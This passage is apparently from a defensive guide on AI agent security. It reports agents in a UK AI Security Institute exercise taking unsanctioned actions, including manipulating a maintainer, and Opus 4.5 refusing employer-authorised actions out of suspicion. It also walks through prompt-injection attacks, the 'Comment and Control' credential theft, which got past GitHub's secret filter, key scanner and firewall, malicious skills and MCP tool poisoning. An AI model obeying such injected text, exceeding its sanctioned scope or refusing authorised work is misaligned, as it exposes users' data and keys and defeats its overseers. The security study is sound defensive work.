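- An attacker extracts the tool definitions. They contain no secret, but the attacker now has the names and inputs of the tools to aim at.

In the tier code example, the leak is only part of the fault. The application also accepts a customer's tier from the conversation, which makes the code useful to an attacker. If the agent program took the tier from the customer's account, as the shop's query takes the customer number from the login session, knowing the code would not help an attacker.

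OWASP's advice, as quoted by Invicti, is to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". Developers can apply this by imagining that the whole context window appears on a public website. Any key in it would need replacing, so it shouldn't have been there. If publication would let a customer get at someone else's records, the access rule was in the wrong place. A paragraph about tone would cause embarrassment at most. SecureFlag adds that tool descriptions should leave out role hints and authorisation requirements, and that each task should come with only the tools it needs.

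A company can still hide its prompts, which takes little effort and makes an attacker work harder. Limiting the number of requests also slows down probing. But a company can't rely on either measure, and AWS titled its advice on leaked system prompts *Designing for the inevitable*.

### Excessive agency

A leaked or broken rule does more damage if the agent has powers that its job doesn't require. OWASP calls such unneeded power Excessive Agency and moved it from sixth place in its 2025 list to third (LLM03) in 2026. The 2025 text defines it as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to go wrong. A developer who removes the unneeded powers therefore doesn't have to predict whether a rule will be misread, lost, false or bypassed by a persuasive prompt.

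OWASP traces the problem to three causes, which often occur together.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools it doesn't need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might install an outside extension that can also edit and delete them. Or a team might replace an extension with a better one but leave the old one available to the model. Open-ended tools are a severe form. If an agent only has to write a file, a tool that runs any command on the machine lets it do far more than that.

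A suitable tool can still have excessive permissions if the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. A tool meant to read from a database may connect with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. The tool's description does not show these extra permissions, so neither the model nor a reviewer of the prompt can tell they exist.

Excessive autonomy means the agent can take a high-impact action without independent approval, such as deleting a user's documents as soon as the model returns the tool call.

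In OWASP's example, a mail assistant should only summarise incoming mail, but its extension can also send messages. An attacker's email induces the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any of three changes would stop this attack. The developer could remove the function by choosing an extension that only reads mail. They could remove the permission by requesting read-only access through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account. Or they could limit the agent's autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The read-only grant is the most dependable because the mail service enforces it, even if the extension is faulty and the user approves messages without reading them.

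An agent can act outside its assigned task without breaking any security control. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In one, an agent tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project. In another, an agent campaigned to manipulate a maintainer into approving a change. The sandbox worked as designed, but in Bhushan's analysis, the agents were able to do more than they were meant to do.

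Granting an agent only the access its task requires is hardest where agents are most useful. OWASP recommends avoiding tools that run arbitrary commands, but a coding agent needs to run commands to build or test most programs. Its developer rarely knows in advance which commands a task will need, so they usually have to limit what the commands can affect, by sandboxing them and running them under restricted accounts.

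### "The model is never the control"

This is the central sentence of Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance, a chapter they wrote with three AWS security specialists for a 2026 e-book. They warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, takes the same position in OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026). He recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around it. AWS sells security services for agents, so it benefits if customers accept the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

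According to Help Net Security, the authors consider default-deny for tool calls the most critical pattern. A policy engine, which is a program that evaluates requests against written rules, checks each call before the agent program runs it. The authors name two, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. In the shop, a check could run like this:

1. The model returns a call to refund £80 on order 881.
2. The agent program sends the policy engine the logged-in customer's number, the action, the order and the amount.
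3. The engine finds a rule that permits refunds under £100 if the order belongs to the customer and the customer's record is marked as verified.
4. All the conditions hold, so the agent program makes the refund. If one of them failed, it would return a refusal to the model.

Suppose the model returns a call to export the customer list. The engine refuses because no rule covers exports. By contrast, prose rules in a system prompt typically list what the agent must not do, so an action that the prompt's author forgot to list remains possible.

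Help Net Security describes default-deny as the measure that still works when the others fail, even if the prompt is poisoned. Default-deny does block calls outside the policy, but it allows any call within the policy, including one based on a lie. For example, a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived can meet every condition in step 3 and collect £80. The policy limits the loss on each refund, and a further rule could limit the number of refunds, but the engine cannot check whether the customer is telling the truth.

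The guidance requires a person to approve any action with serious consequences, however confident the system is. Low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high. This division works only if the policy, not the model, determines which actions count as high-impact. The approver also needs to see the actual recipient and content of an email, since a deceived model may give a misleading summary.

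The paper also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm, on the grounds that a warning won't make an agent stop and reconsider as it might a person. A circuit breaker would help in a case like Yue's inbox, because a program can easily detect a large number of emails being deleted in quick succession.

### What prose rules are still good for

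Developers still have good reason to keep their written rules, because most users aren't attackers and most of an agent's possible mistakes are ordinary ones. Suppose an agent would email the wrong person once in 200 messages without a reminder to check the address, and once in 2,000 with it. The reminder would prevent nine in ten of these mistakes. It is a poor defence against someone who is trying to cause the mistake, but it takes very little effort to add and makes the agent more reliable for everyone else.

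Written rules also make enforced ones work better. If a written rule requires the model to check the delivery record before drafting a refund, the person who approves refunds sees fewer bad drafts and can review each one more carefully. An agent with written instructions not to change the production database can tell the user about that limit instead of trying commands that the database will reject.

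Some rules can't be expressed as permissions. A payroll assistant needs to read salaries to prepare payslips, and the payroll clerk who uses it is entitled to see the same figures. If the clerk asks the agent which colleagues earn more than she does, the request involves the same person, tool and records as her normal work. Only the purpose differs, and database permissions don't normally depend on purpose. A sentence in the system prompt can at least make the agent decline or ask why she needs to know. "Ask if a request seems unusual" and "make the smallest change that fixes the problem" are also hard to turn into permissions, because a programmer would struggle to define "unusual" or "smallest" in advance.

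OWASP's advice allows this. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP's AI security project says hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy enforcement. Rittenhouse and Johnson's "never" sounds stricter, but the two positions are compatible if "control" means a measure that must withstand a determined attacker.

Prose suits rules that call for judgement, provided the organisation can tolerate an occasional failure. The shop can use it to guide the agent on tone, when to offer a discount within a fixed limit, and when to hand a conversation to a person. It shouldn't rely on prose to protect other customers' addresses, because one disclosure can't be undone and a dishonest customer has a reason to keep trying. The payroll case falls in between. The sentence about purpose is useful, but the employer should also log which salaries the clerk looks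 up through the agent, as it presumably would if she opened the records herself.

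## Outside text that the agent obeys

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will come across it in its ordinary work. The attacker never talks to the agent, unlike a customer who has to argue with it to get around a shop's written rule.

Suppose a letting agency has an agent that handles repair requests from a form on its website. The agent can read the requests, look up tenants' files, send email and delete duplicate requests. An attack could go like this:

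1. The attacker places the text. They fill in the form with a complaint about a boiler and add a paragraph, worded like an office procedure, telling the reader to send the files of everyone in the building to a contractor's address.
2. The agent reads the text during a legitimate task. An employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's requests, and the agent program adds the whole submission to the context window.
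3. The model adopts the paragraph as an instruction. It returns a call to look up the tenants' files.
4. Permitted tools do the harm. The agent program runs the call, because the agent is allowed to read tenants' files. The model then returns a call to email them, which the agent is also allowed to do.

The employee may see only a message that the requests are done.

The attack depends on the third step and can fail there. Willison traces the weakness to language models' ability to follow written instructions, which is also what makes them useful. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh a label, which may explain why an attacker would imitate an office procedure.

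An attacker usually needs no special access to place the text. Some calendar programs add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so an agent that summarises the day's meetings will read whatever a stranger wrote in the agenda. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require the user to type anything. The attacker can also hide the text from people, for example by making it white on a white background, or put it in something the user installs, such as a skill.

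### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

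The compiler had two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, and could not specify which one the operating system should apply. The letting agency's agent is in a similar position. The agency gave it permission to read tenants' files, and a stranger has asked it to do so, but the file tool checks only whether the agent has permission.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission to write in the directory. Similarly, an agent that only sorts repair requests is harmless, but it becomes a risk when someone connects it to the tenants' files, even if its instructions and the form stay the same.

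An attacker can do more to an agent than Tymshare's customer could do to the compiler. The customer controlled one value, a file name, and the compiler always used it for the same purpose. The paragraph in the repair form can influence which tool the agent runs, what input the tool receives and how often it runs.

The analogy also makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler switch between its two sets of permissions each time it opened a file, though some applications soon needed more than two. A programmer can add those switches because separate parts of the compiler's code write the statistics and the debugging output. A model has no separate code for requests from the agency and requests from strangers, so there is no obvious place to add a switch.

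Hardy's preferred remedy, the capability, applies better to agents. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer without one for the billing file could not pass one on. An agent program could likewise give the agent access only to the file of the tenant whose request it is handling, much as the shop's query returned only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent could still send that file to the wrong person.

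### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an injection can lead to stolen data. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The letting agency's agent has all three, and removing any one of them stops the theft of the files:

| Part removed | Change to the agent | Effect on the theft | Can the attacker still have requests deleted? |
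|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It has no access to tenants' files | It can email the attacker but has no files to send | Yes |
| Untrusted content | It receives only menu choices, such as the type of fault | The attacker's paragraph never reaches the model | No, though the agent may delete one by mistake |
| A way to send data out | It can send only a fixed acknowledgement to the tenant's registered address | The files may enter the context window, but the attacker doesn't receive them | Yes |

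An attacker can get requests deleted if the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that deletes, even if nothing is sent back to the attacker. Likewise, a fraudulent payment requires a tool that can pay but no private data. An agent that passes Willison's test can therefore still do serious damage, so the developer has to restrict its destructive tools separately.

Of the three parts, developers often try to remove the agent's ability to send data out. Willison has collected dozens of such attacks and says vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. But there are many routes, including the web address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks, either of which can contain stolen data. Users also create new combinations of the three parts when they connect tools from different sources. GitHub's official MCP server had all three by itself.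 It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it found in a proposed change.

An agent that can contact only approved addresses can still leak data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case involving Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A filter limited Cowork to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Following the instructions, the agent used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

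Anthropic now treats each address on such a list as permission to use every function available there. It fixed the fault with a program that inspects traffic to the API and rejects any key except the session's own.

### A prompt that an employee pasted

The attacker's text can also come through the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request to collaborate, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but it also included an instruction to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

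The 96% attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded with a single prompt after someone had pasted it. It doesn't measure how many employees would paste it or how well other prompts would work. Even so, a theft that succeeds almost every time is a serious result for an agent whose developer trains it to resist injections.

This was a direct injection because the text arrived in the user's message, although the user was the victim. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user intends. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts sending credentials to a stranger, the action doesn't fit the request, and a classifier (a model that sorts text or actions into categories) can flag the mismatch. Here, the user's message contained the instruction to send the credentials, so the action matched the request. The employee presumably wanted to help a colleague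 without giving away any keys, but nothing in the context window showed this. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The company concludes that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft. A file restriction could have kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, and an egress control (a rule enforced outside the model on where data may go) could have blocked the transfer.

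A check that looked for credentials leaving the machine, regardless of the user's intent, might have caught some runs. But the prompt had the agent encode the credentials first, which would defeat a search for recognisable keys, and developers sometimes have good reason to send a key to a new service. The file restriction and the egress control don't depend on distinguishing legitimate transfers from theft.

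After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in the company's Slack. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, which meant that a prompt written for a direct injection could now work as an indirect one. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Comment and Control

Coding agents often work in places where strangers are expected to post text. On GitHub, anyone can usually open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change) in a public project. GitHub Actions can start a job automatically when someone does, and some projects use it to run an agent that answers the issue or reviews the pull request. The job's environment often contains the project's keys.

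In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that text in issues and pull requests could make three such agents expose those keys. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control" because both the instructions and the stolen keys travel through GitHub. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channels that attackers use to direct malware. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) includes his own account.

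Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inserted pull request titles directly into the agent's prompt. A hostile title led the agent to run commands that revealed its keys. The job then posted the keys in a public comment as if they were a security finding, and they also appeared in the job's log, which few people read. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its key in a public issue after reading hostile text in an issue's title and comments.

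With both agents, the attacker could often start the job too, by opening the issue or pull request, without waiting for an employee to give the agent work. But by default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when someone proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so the attack by pull request works only where maintainers have relaxed that rule.

GitHub's Copilot agent was a harder target. A maintainer had to assign the issue to it, but the hostile instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had also added three protections outside the model, and Guan got past all of them:

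| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter removed secrets from the commands that the agent ran | Other processes on the same machine still held them, and a command could read them there |
| A scanner searched the agent's changes for keys | It looked for recognisable patterns, and the agent had encoded the keys |
| A firewall limited where the agent could send data | It allowed GitHub, where the agent published the keys in a pull request |

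The firewall had the same weakness as Cowork's list of approved addresses. Copilot has to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

All three companies paid Guan for his reports, but they seemed to disagree somewhat about who is responsible. Anthropic rated the fault's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It said its tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added a warning to the documentation and blocked the command Guan had used. Guan replied that a different command gives the same result. He recommends restricting an agent to a short list of permitted tools. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it, paid $500 and called the fault an "architectural limitation".

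Guan describes a direct conflict between these agents' need to read text from strangers and their need for secrets to do their job. The need for secrets is weaker than he suggests. The agent program needs a key to call the model, but the commands that the model requests usually don't need it. GitHub's filter was meant to keep the key separate from those commands, but it failed because both were still on the same machine.

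### Injections in the wild

Guan's attacks were demonstrations, and Anthropic's was an exercise. Reports of injections "in the wild" can refer to planted text, attempts that a filter flagged, or attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. The figures for planted text are much larger than those for successful thefts.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 phrases typical of injections. The researchers checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Two further sources raised the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were attempts to obtain information, of which nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted secrets.

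Much of the rest came from websites' efforts to resist programs that copy their content. Site operators themselves had planted about 81% of the injections in the crawl. Across all the sources, more than 8,000 injections were meant to make a model produce garbage, about 4,100 prohibited it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal that they were bots. (One injection could have several purposes.) A few dozen promoted job candidates to recruitment software.

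Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such text. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates are for the crude text that people have actually planted, most of it copied from a few dozen templates. The search could find only stock phrases, so it would probably have missed a prompt like the one in Anthropic's exercise, which looked like routine instructions.

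Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several versions of the same public archive. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and a page that tried to trap agents in an endless stream of text. A small number of injections aimed at stealing data and others at deleting the reader's files, but most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying count, so the increase could amount to very few pages. The archive also omits most social media, and a scan of public web pages can't detect attacks sent by email.

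*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found two campaigns with a clear criminal purpose. One used a fake documentation page for a software library, where hidden text told coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. The other promoted an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, as the genuine site. Zscaler tested both on its own agent with 26 models. Four made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. Although the campaigns were real, the payments took place in Zscaler's tests and are not evidence that anyone lost money.

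Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* states that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point, which sells security products, takes this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, because attacks hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer. Length is only indirect evidence of this, and the detections may include failed attacks and false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200 would produce half of that 1% by itself. However, false alarms alone would not easily explain the fivefold rise unless the filter or the mix of customers changed.

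Criminals are at least preparing to use prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, sold on closed forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint acknowledges that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers. It suspects attackers have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well.

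At least one theft does appear to have succeeded. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against it to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software. Snyk explains how a single issue could lead to this:

1. The issue's title induces the agent to install a package that the attacker controls.
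2. The package plants malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's automated jobs share.
3. The nightly publishing job loads those files, and the attacker steals its credentials.

The attacker could steal the publishing credentials without their ever entering the agent's context window, because the agent could run a stranger's code in an environment that shared files with a more privileged job. Keeping private data away from the agent would therefore not have prevented this theft. The attacker needed both the injection and an ordinary weakness in the build system.

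On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, this version was available for about eight hours and differed from the previous release only in also installing OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Cline found no malicious code in it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that reported about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package several times.

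Some thefts have probably gone undetected. Anthropic warns that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Cline's attacker published a release that anyone could inspect, but an attacker who used an agent to copy a few files and did nothing public with them would be much harder to notice.

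## Skills, tool descriptions and project files written by others

The letting agency's agent has a reason to obey an installed skill, because somebody installed it for that purpose, but no good reason to obey a paragraph in a repair form. *SkillHarm* (2026) describes skills as privileged because an agent should follow their instructions and run their scripts as well as read them.

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Some mark outside text as data, some train the model to ignore commands in it, and some search it for anything that looks like a command. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue in *SKILL-INJECT* (2026) that these defences fit skills poorly, because a skill consists entirely of instructions. Every SKILL.md file contains commands, so when a detector finds one, somebody still has to work out whether it is harmful.

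Skills, tool descriptions and project files give an agent's instructions a supply chain, much like that of ordinary software. Any party in it can change how the agent behaves for users they have never met: the skill's author, the marketplace, whoever controls the pages the skill links to, the operators of MCP servers, and everyone who can change a project's files.

### Skills with the user's permissions

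Installing a skill usually gives its scripts full use of the user's account. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill named math-calculator. According to its description, the skill did arithmetic, but one of its scripts opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the user's machine. A calculator needs no network access, but the script had it because the user did, through the same ambient authority that let the release skill read the chat key.

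Attacking through a malicious skill also takes less work than a conventional intrusion. An intruder has to find a way into the machine and then gain further rights, whereas the skill's author gets access and those rights when the user installs it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does. Once a user has approved a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill described as a GIF maker that also downloaded and ran ransomware.

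Asking users for permission more often adds less protection than one might hope. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably harmless.

### How many skills are dangerous

Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 31,132 skills collected from the marketplaces skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% contained at least one vulnerability. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 98,380 skills from the same marketplaces and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious.

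The first study used a detection program called SkillScan, which worked in two stages:

1. A scanner searched each skill's instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as code that reads stored keys. A set of ready-made classifiers looked for manipulative or disguised text. Together they picked out 12,847 skills.
2. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each of these in full and judged whether it was vulnerable. That left 8,126.

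The researchers tested SkillScan on 200 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight others. Allowing for such errors and for the model's inconsistency between runs, they estimated the true share of vulnerable skills at between 23% and 30%.

| Category | Example | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | A script collects keys and sends them to an outside address | 4,133 (13.3%) |
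| Privilege escalation | A script runs commands with administrator rights for no clear reason | 3,671 (11.8%) |
| Supply chain | A skill downloads a script from the web and runs it | 2,296 (7.4%) |
| Prompt injection | A comment hides instructions for the agent | 209 (0.7%) |

Some skills fall into several categories.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly to cover deliberate malware, careless code, and anything that could enable harm, because SkillScan can't reliably tell them apart. Almost half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity faults. A typical one, also very common in ordinary software, is an unpinned dependency, where the skill installs another package without specifying a version and will accept whatever its publisher releases next.

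Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2% had high-severity ones that, according to the paper, strongly suggest malicious intent. That description is too strong, because the high-severity patterns include reading credentials and fetching outside scripts, which legitimate skills sometimes do. When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. SkillScan also flagged 67% of skills for security testing, but reviewers who checked 60 of the flagged ones by hand judged about two-thirds to be legitimate tools that need to look for passwords.

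However, the researchers had to leave out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared before they could analyse it. Malicious skills are probably more likely than others to disappear, so this would make them look rarer than they are.

In the second study, Liu, Chen and colleagues sought to confirm which skills were deliberately malicious, so they excluded faults caused by negligence. They used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 suspect skills, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake keys and recorded its files and network traffic. Two researchers separately reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious, and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, all of which the marketplaces removed.

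This count is a minimum because it includes only skills that acted maliciously within 60 seconds. The researchers re-examined a tenth of the unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed because the attacks needed several sessions. If that sample was typical, the remaining suspects included about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93% of the sample had triggers that never fired during the test. Dormant triggers are not necessarily malicious, but there were so many that the true total could be well above 240.

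*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate in a larger collection, with 400 confirmed malicious skills among about 150,000 on seven marketplaces, or roughly 0.27%. Three marketplaces that say they have security checks hosted 262 of the malicious skills.

There are fewer attackers than malicious skills. A single actor produced 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, mostly by filling in a template that imitated known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) catalogues 703 malicious skills on ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) offer a harmless-looking task but claim that the user or agent must install something else first. The paper attributes this uniformity to a few large campaigns.

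### Commands inside the prose

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 flaws in their 157 skills, 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable files. They describe this as a natural-language attack surface that ordinary package marketplaces don't have.

But SKILL.md can contain shell commands as well as prose, and the most common flaw was downloading and running outside code. Only 209 of the 632 flaws involved manipulating the agent through instructions, so at least 323 of the 532 flaws in SKILL.md files were of some other kind. *MalSkillBench* reaches a similar conclusion about ClawHub, where most of the malicious skills are conventional malware repackaged as skills.

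SkillScan flagged as vulnerable 40.6% of the skills that came with scripts and 24.2% of those without, a rate about 1.7 times as high. (The paper says skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio.) Only one skill in nine had a script, so most of the flagged skills had none, yet SkillScan found prompt injection in just 0.7% of all skills.

The text around malicious code still matters because an agent may simply run a command labelled "install this first", whereas a person may wonder why a calculator needs it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 further malicious skills, 34 of which were installers of this sort that ran with the user's permissions. In a minority of cases, the text itself is the attack. Sixteen of the 157 confirmed skills tried to override the agent's other instructions without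 fetching any outside code.

### One instruction, two meanings

SKILL-INJECT, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, tests how often agents obey malicious instructions in skills. A marketplace study can't measure this by counting suspicious skills. Each of the benchmark's 202 pairs combines a malicious addition to a skill with a task for which an agent would use that skill. In 76 pairs the addition is obviously harmful, such as an order to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In the other 126, its effect depends on the context.

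For example, a skill for making presentations contains an instruction to back up each edited file to a central server. This is a sensible office rule if the server belongs to the user's employer, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. Nobody can tell which it is from the instruction alone, because it depends on facts about the company.

Schmotz and colleagues put those facts in the system prompt. They ran each contextual case without a policy, with a policy that authorised the action, and with one that prohibited it. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each with several models from 2025. The figures below give the share of cases in which the agent carried out the added instruction in a single run. They cover 221 cases (82 obvious and 139 contextual), slightly more than the 202 pairs in the benchmark's description.

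| Model | Obviously harmful | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, prohibited | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
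| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

An ideal agent would score 0% when the policy prohibits an action and 100% when the policy authorises it. None of the models came close to both scores. The warning reduced compliance in every case, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the prohibited instructions.

Understanding of context does not explain why the safest models were safe. Gemini 3 Flash's rate for authorised actions was 29 percentage points higher than its rate for prohibited ones, compared with a difference of 15 points for GPT-5.2 and nine for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 carried out fewer authorised instructions than prohibited ones. In its written reasoning, it noted that the policy and the skill mentioned the same unfamiliar server, and took the policy to be part of the attack. An employer who wanted to authorise backups would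 write the permission in the system prompt, and an agent with this suspicion would refuse to make them. The suspicion would be reasonable if strangers could edit the system prompt. Haiku 4.5's rates may have been low because it followed fewer instructions of any kind. Without a policy, it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5.

Where the attacker puts the instruction also affects the result. Across the contextual cases, attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script, often because the model ran the script without reading it, and 53.8% of the time when it was in SKILL.md. The agent program loads the skill's description into the system prompt at startup. With the prohibiting policy in force, adding one sentence to that description raised the average attack success rate across three models from 26% to 44%.

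Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. The researchers put each of 36 obviously harmful instructions at five different points in the same skill, and Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 67% of them at least once. An attacker can run such trials privately and publish only the version that works.

*SkillSecurer* (2026) quotes these results loosely, giving the success rate as 7–17% for Opus 4.5 and 57–83% for Gemini models. In each range, the lower figure matches single attempts at prohibited actions and the higher figure matches repeated attempts at obviously harmful ones. Both Gemini figures are for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

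The models in the table now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date, but later work suggests that the weakness lasted at least into the next generation. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 attempted the injected action in 36% of 139 test scenarios drawn from the same benchmark. *SkillSecurer* also reports that SkillJect, an automated attack that rewrites SKILL.md after observing how the agent responds, succeeded in 34–57% of attempts against the newer Sonnet 4.6. Because SkillJect is adaptive, the two results don't show whether Sonnet 4.6 is more or less vulnerable than Sonnet 4.5.

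### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies can also contain hostile instructions, and a person who sees only a tool's name in a menu cannot notice them. Invariant Labs warned of this attack in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025 and called it "tool poisoning".

A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never uses it. All the tool descriptions share one context window, so one tool's description can include instructions for using another. Security engineers call this "shadowing".

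A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent that had access to two MCP servers. One was a genuine server for WhatsApp and the other belonged to the attacker. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* sets out the steps:

1. A developer installs the attacker's server, which appears to offer a harmless trivia tool, and approves it.
2. After approval, the server replaces the tool's description with a poisoned one.
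3. The developer asks the agent to send someone a WhatsApp message.
4. The model, following the poisoned description, calls the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number as the recipient.
5. The message that goes out contains the developer's message history.

The second step exploits the fact that MCP lets servers change their list of tools. The description the developer had approved no longer existed.

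SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) slightly overstates the attack's effect when it concludes that approval prompts became irrelevant because the agent misused a tool the user had already approved. An attentive user can still catch the wrong number if the prompt shows each message's recipient and text.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Someone who tests the tool without typing the phrase will see nothing wrong. PolicyLayer points out that a poisoned tool affects every later session that uses the server, unlike an injection in a single web page.

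### Commands that run before the model reads them

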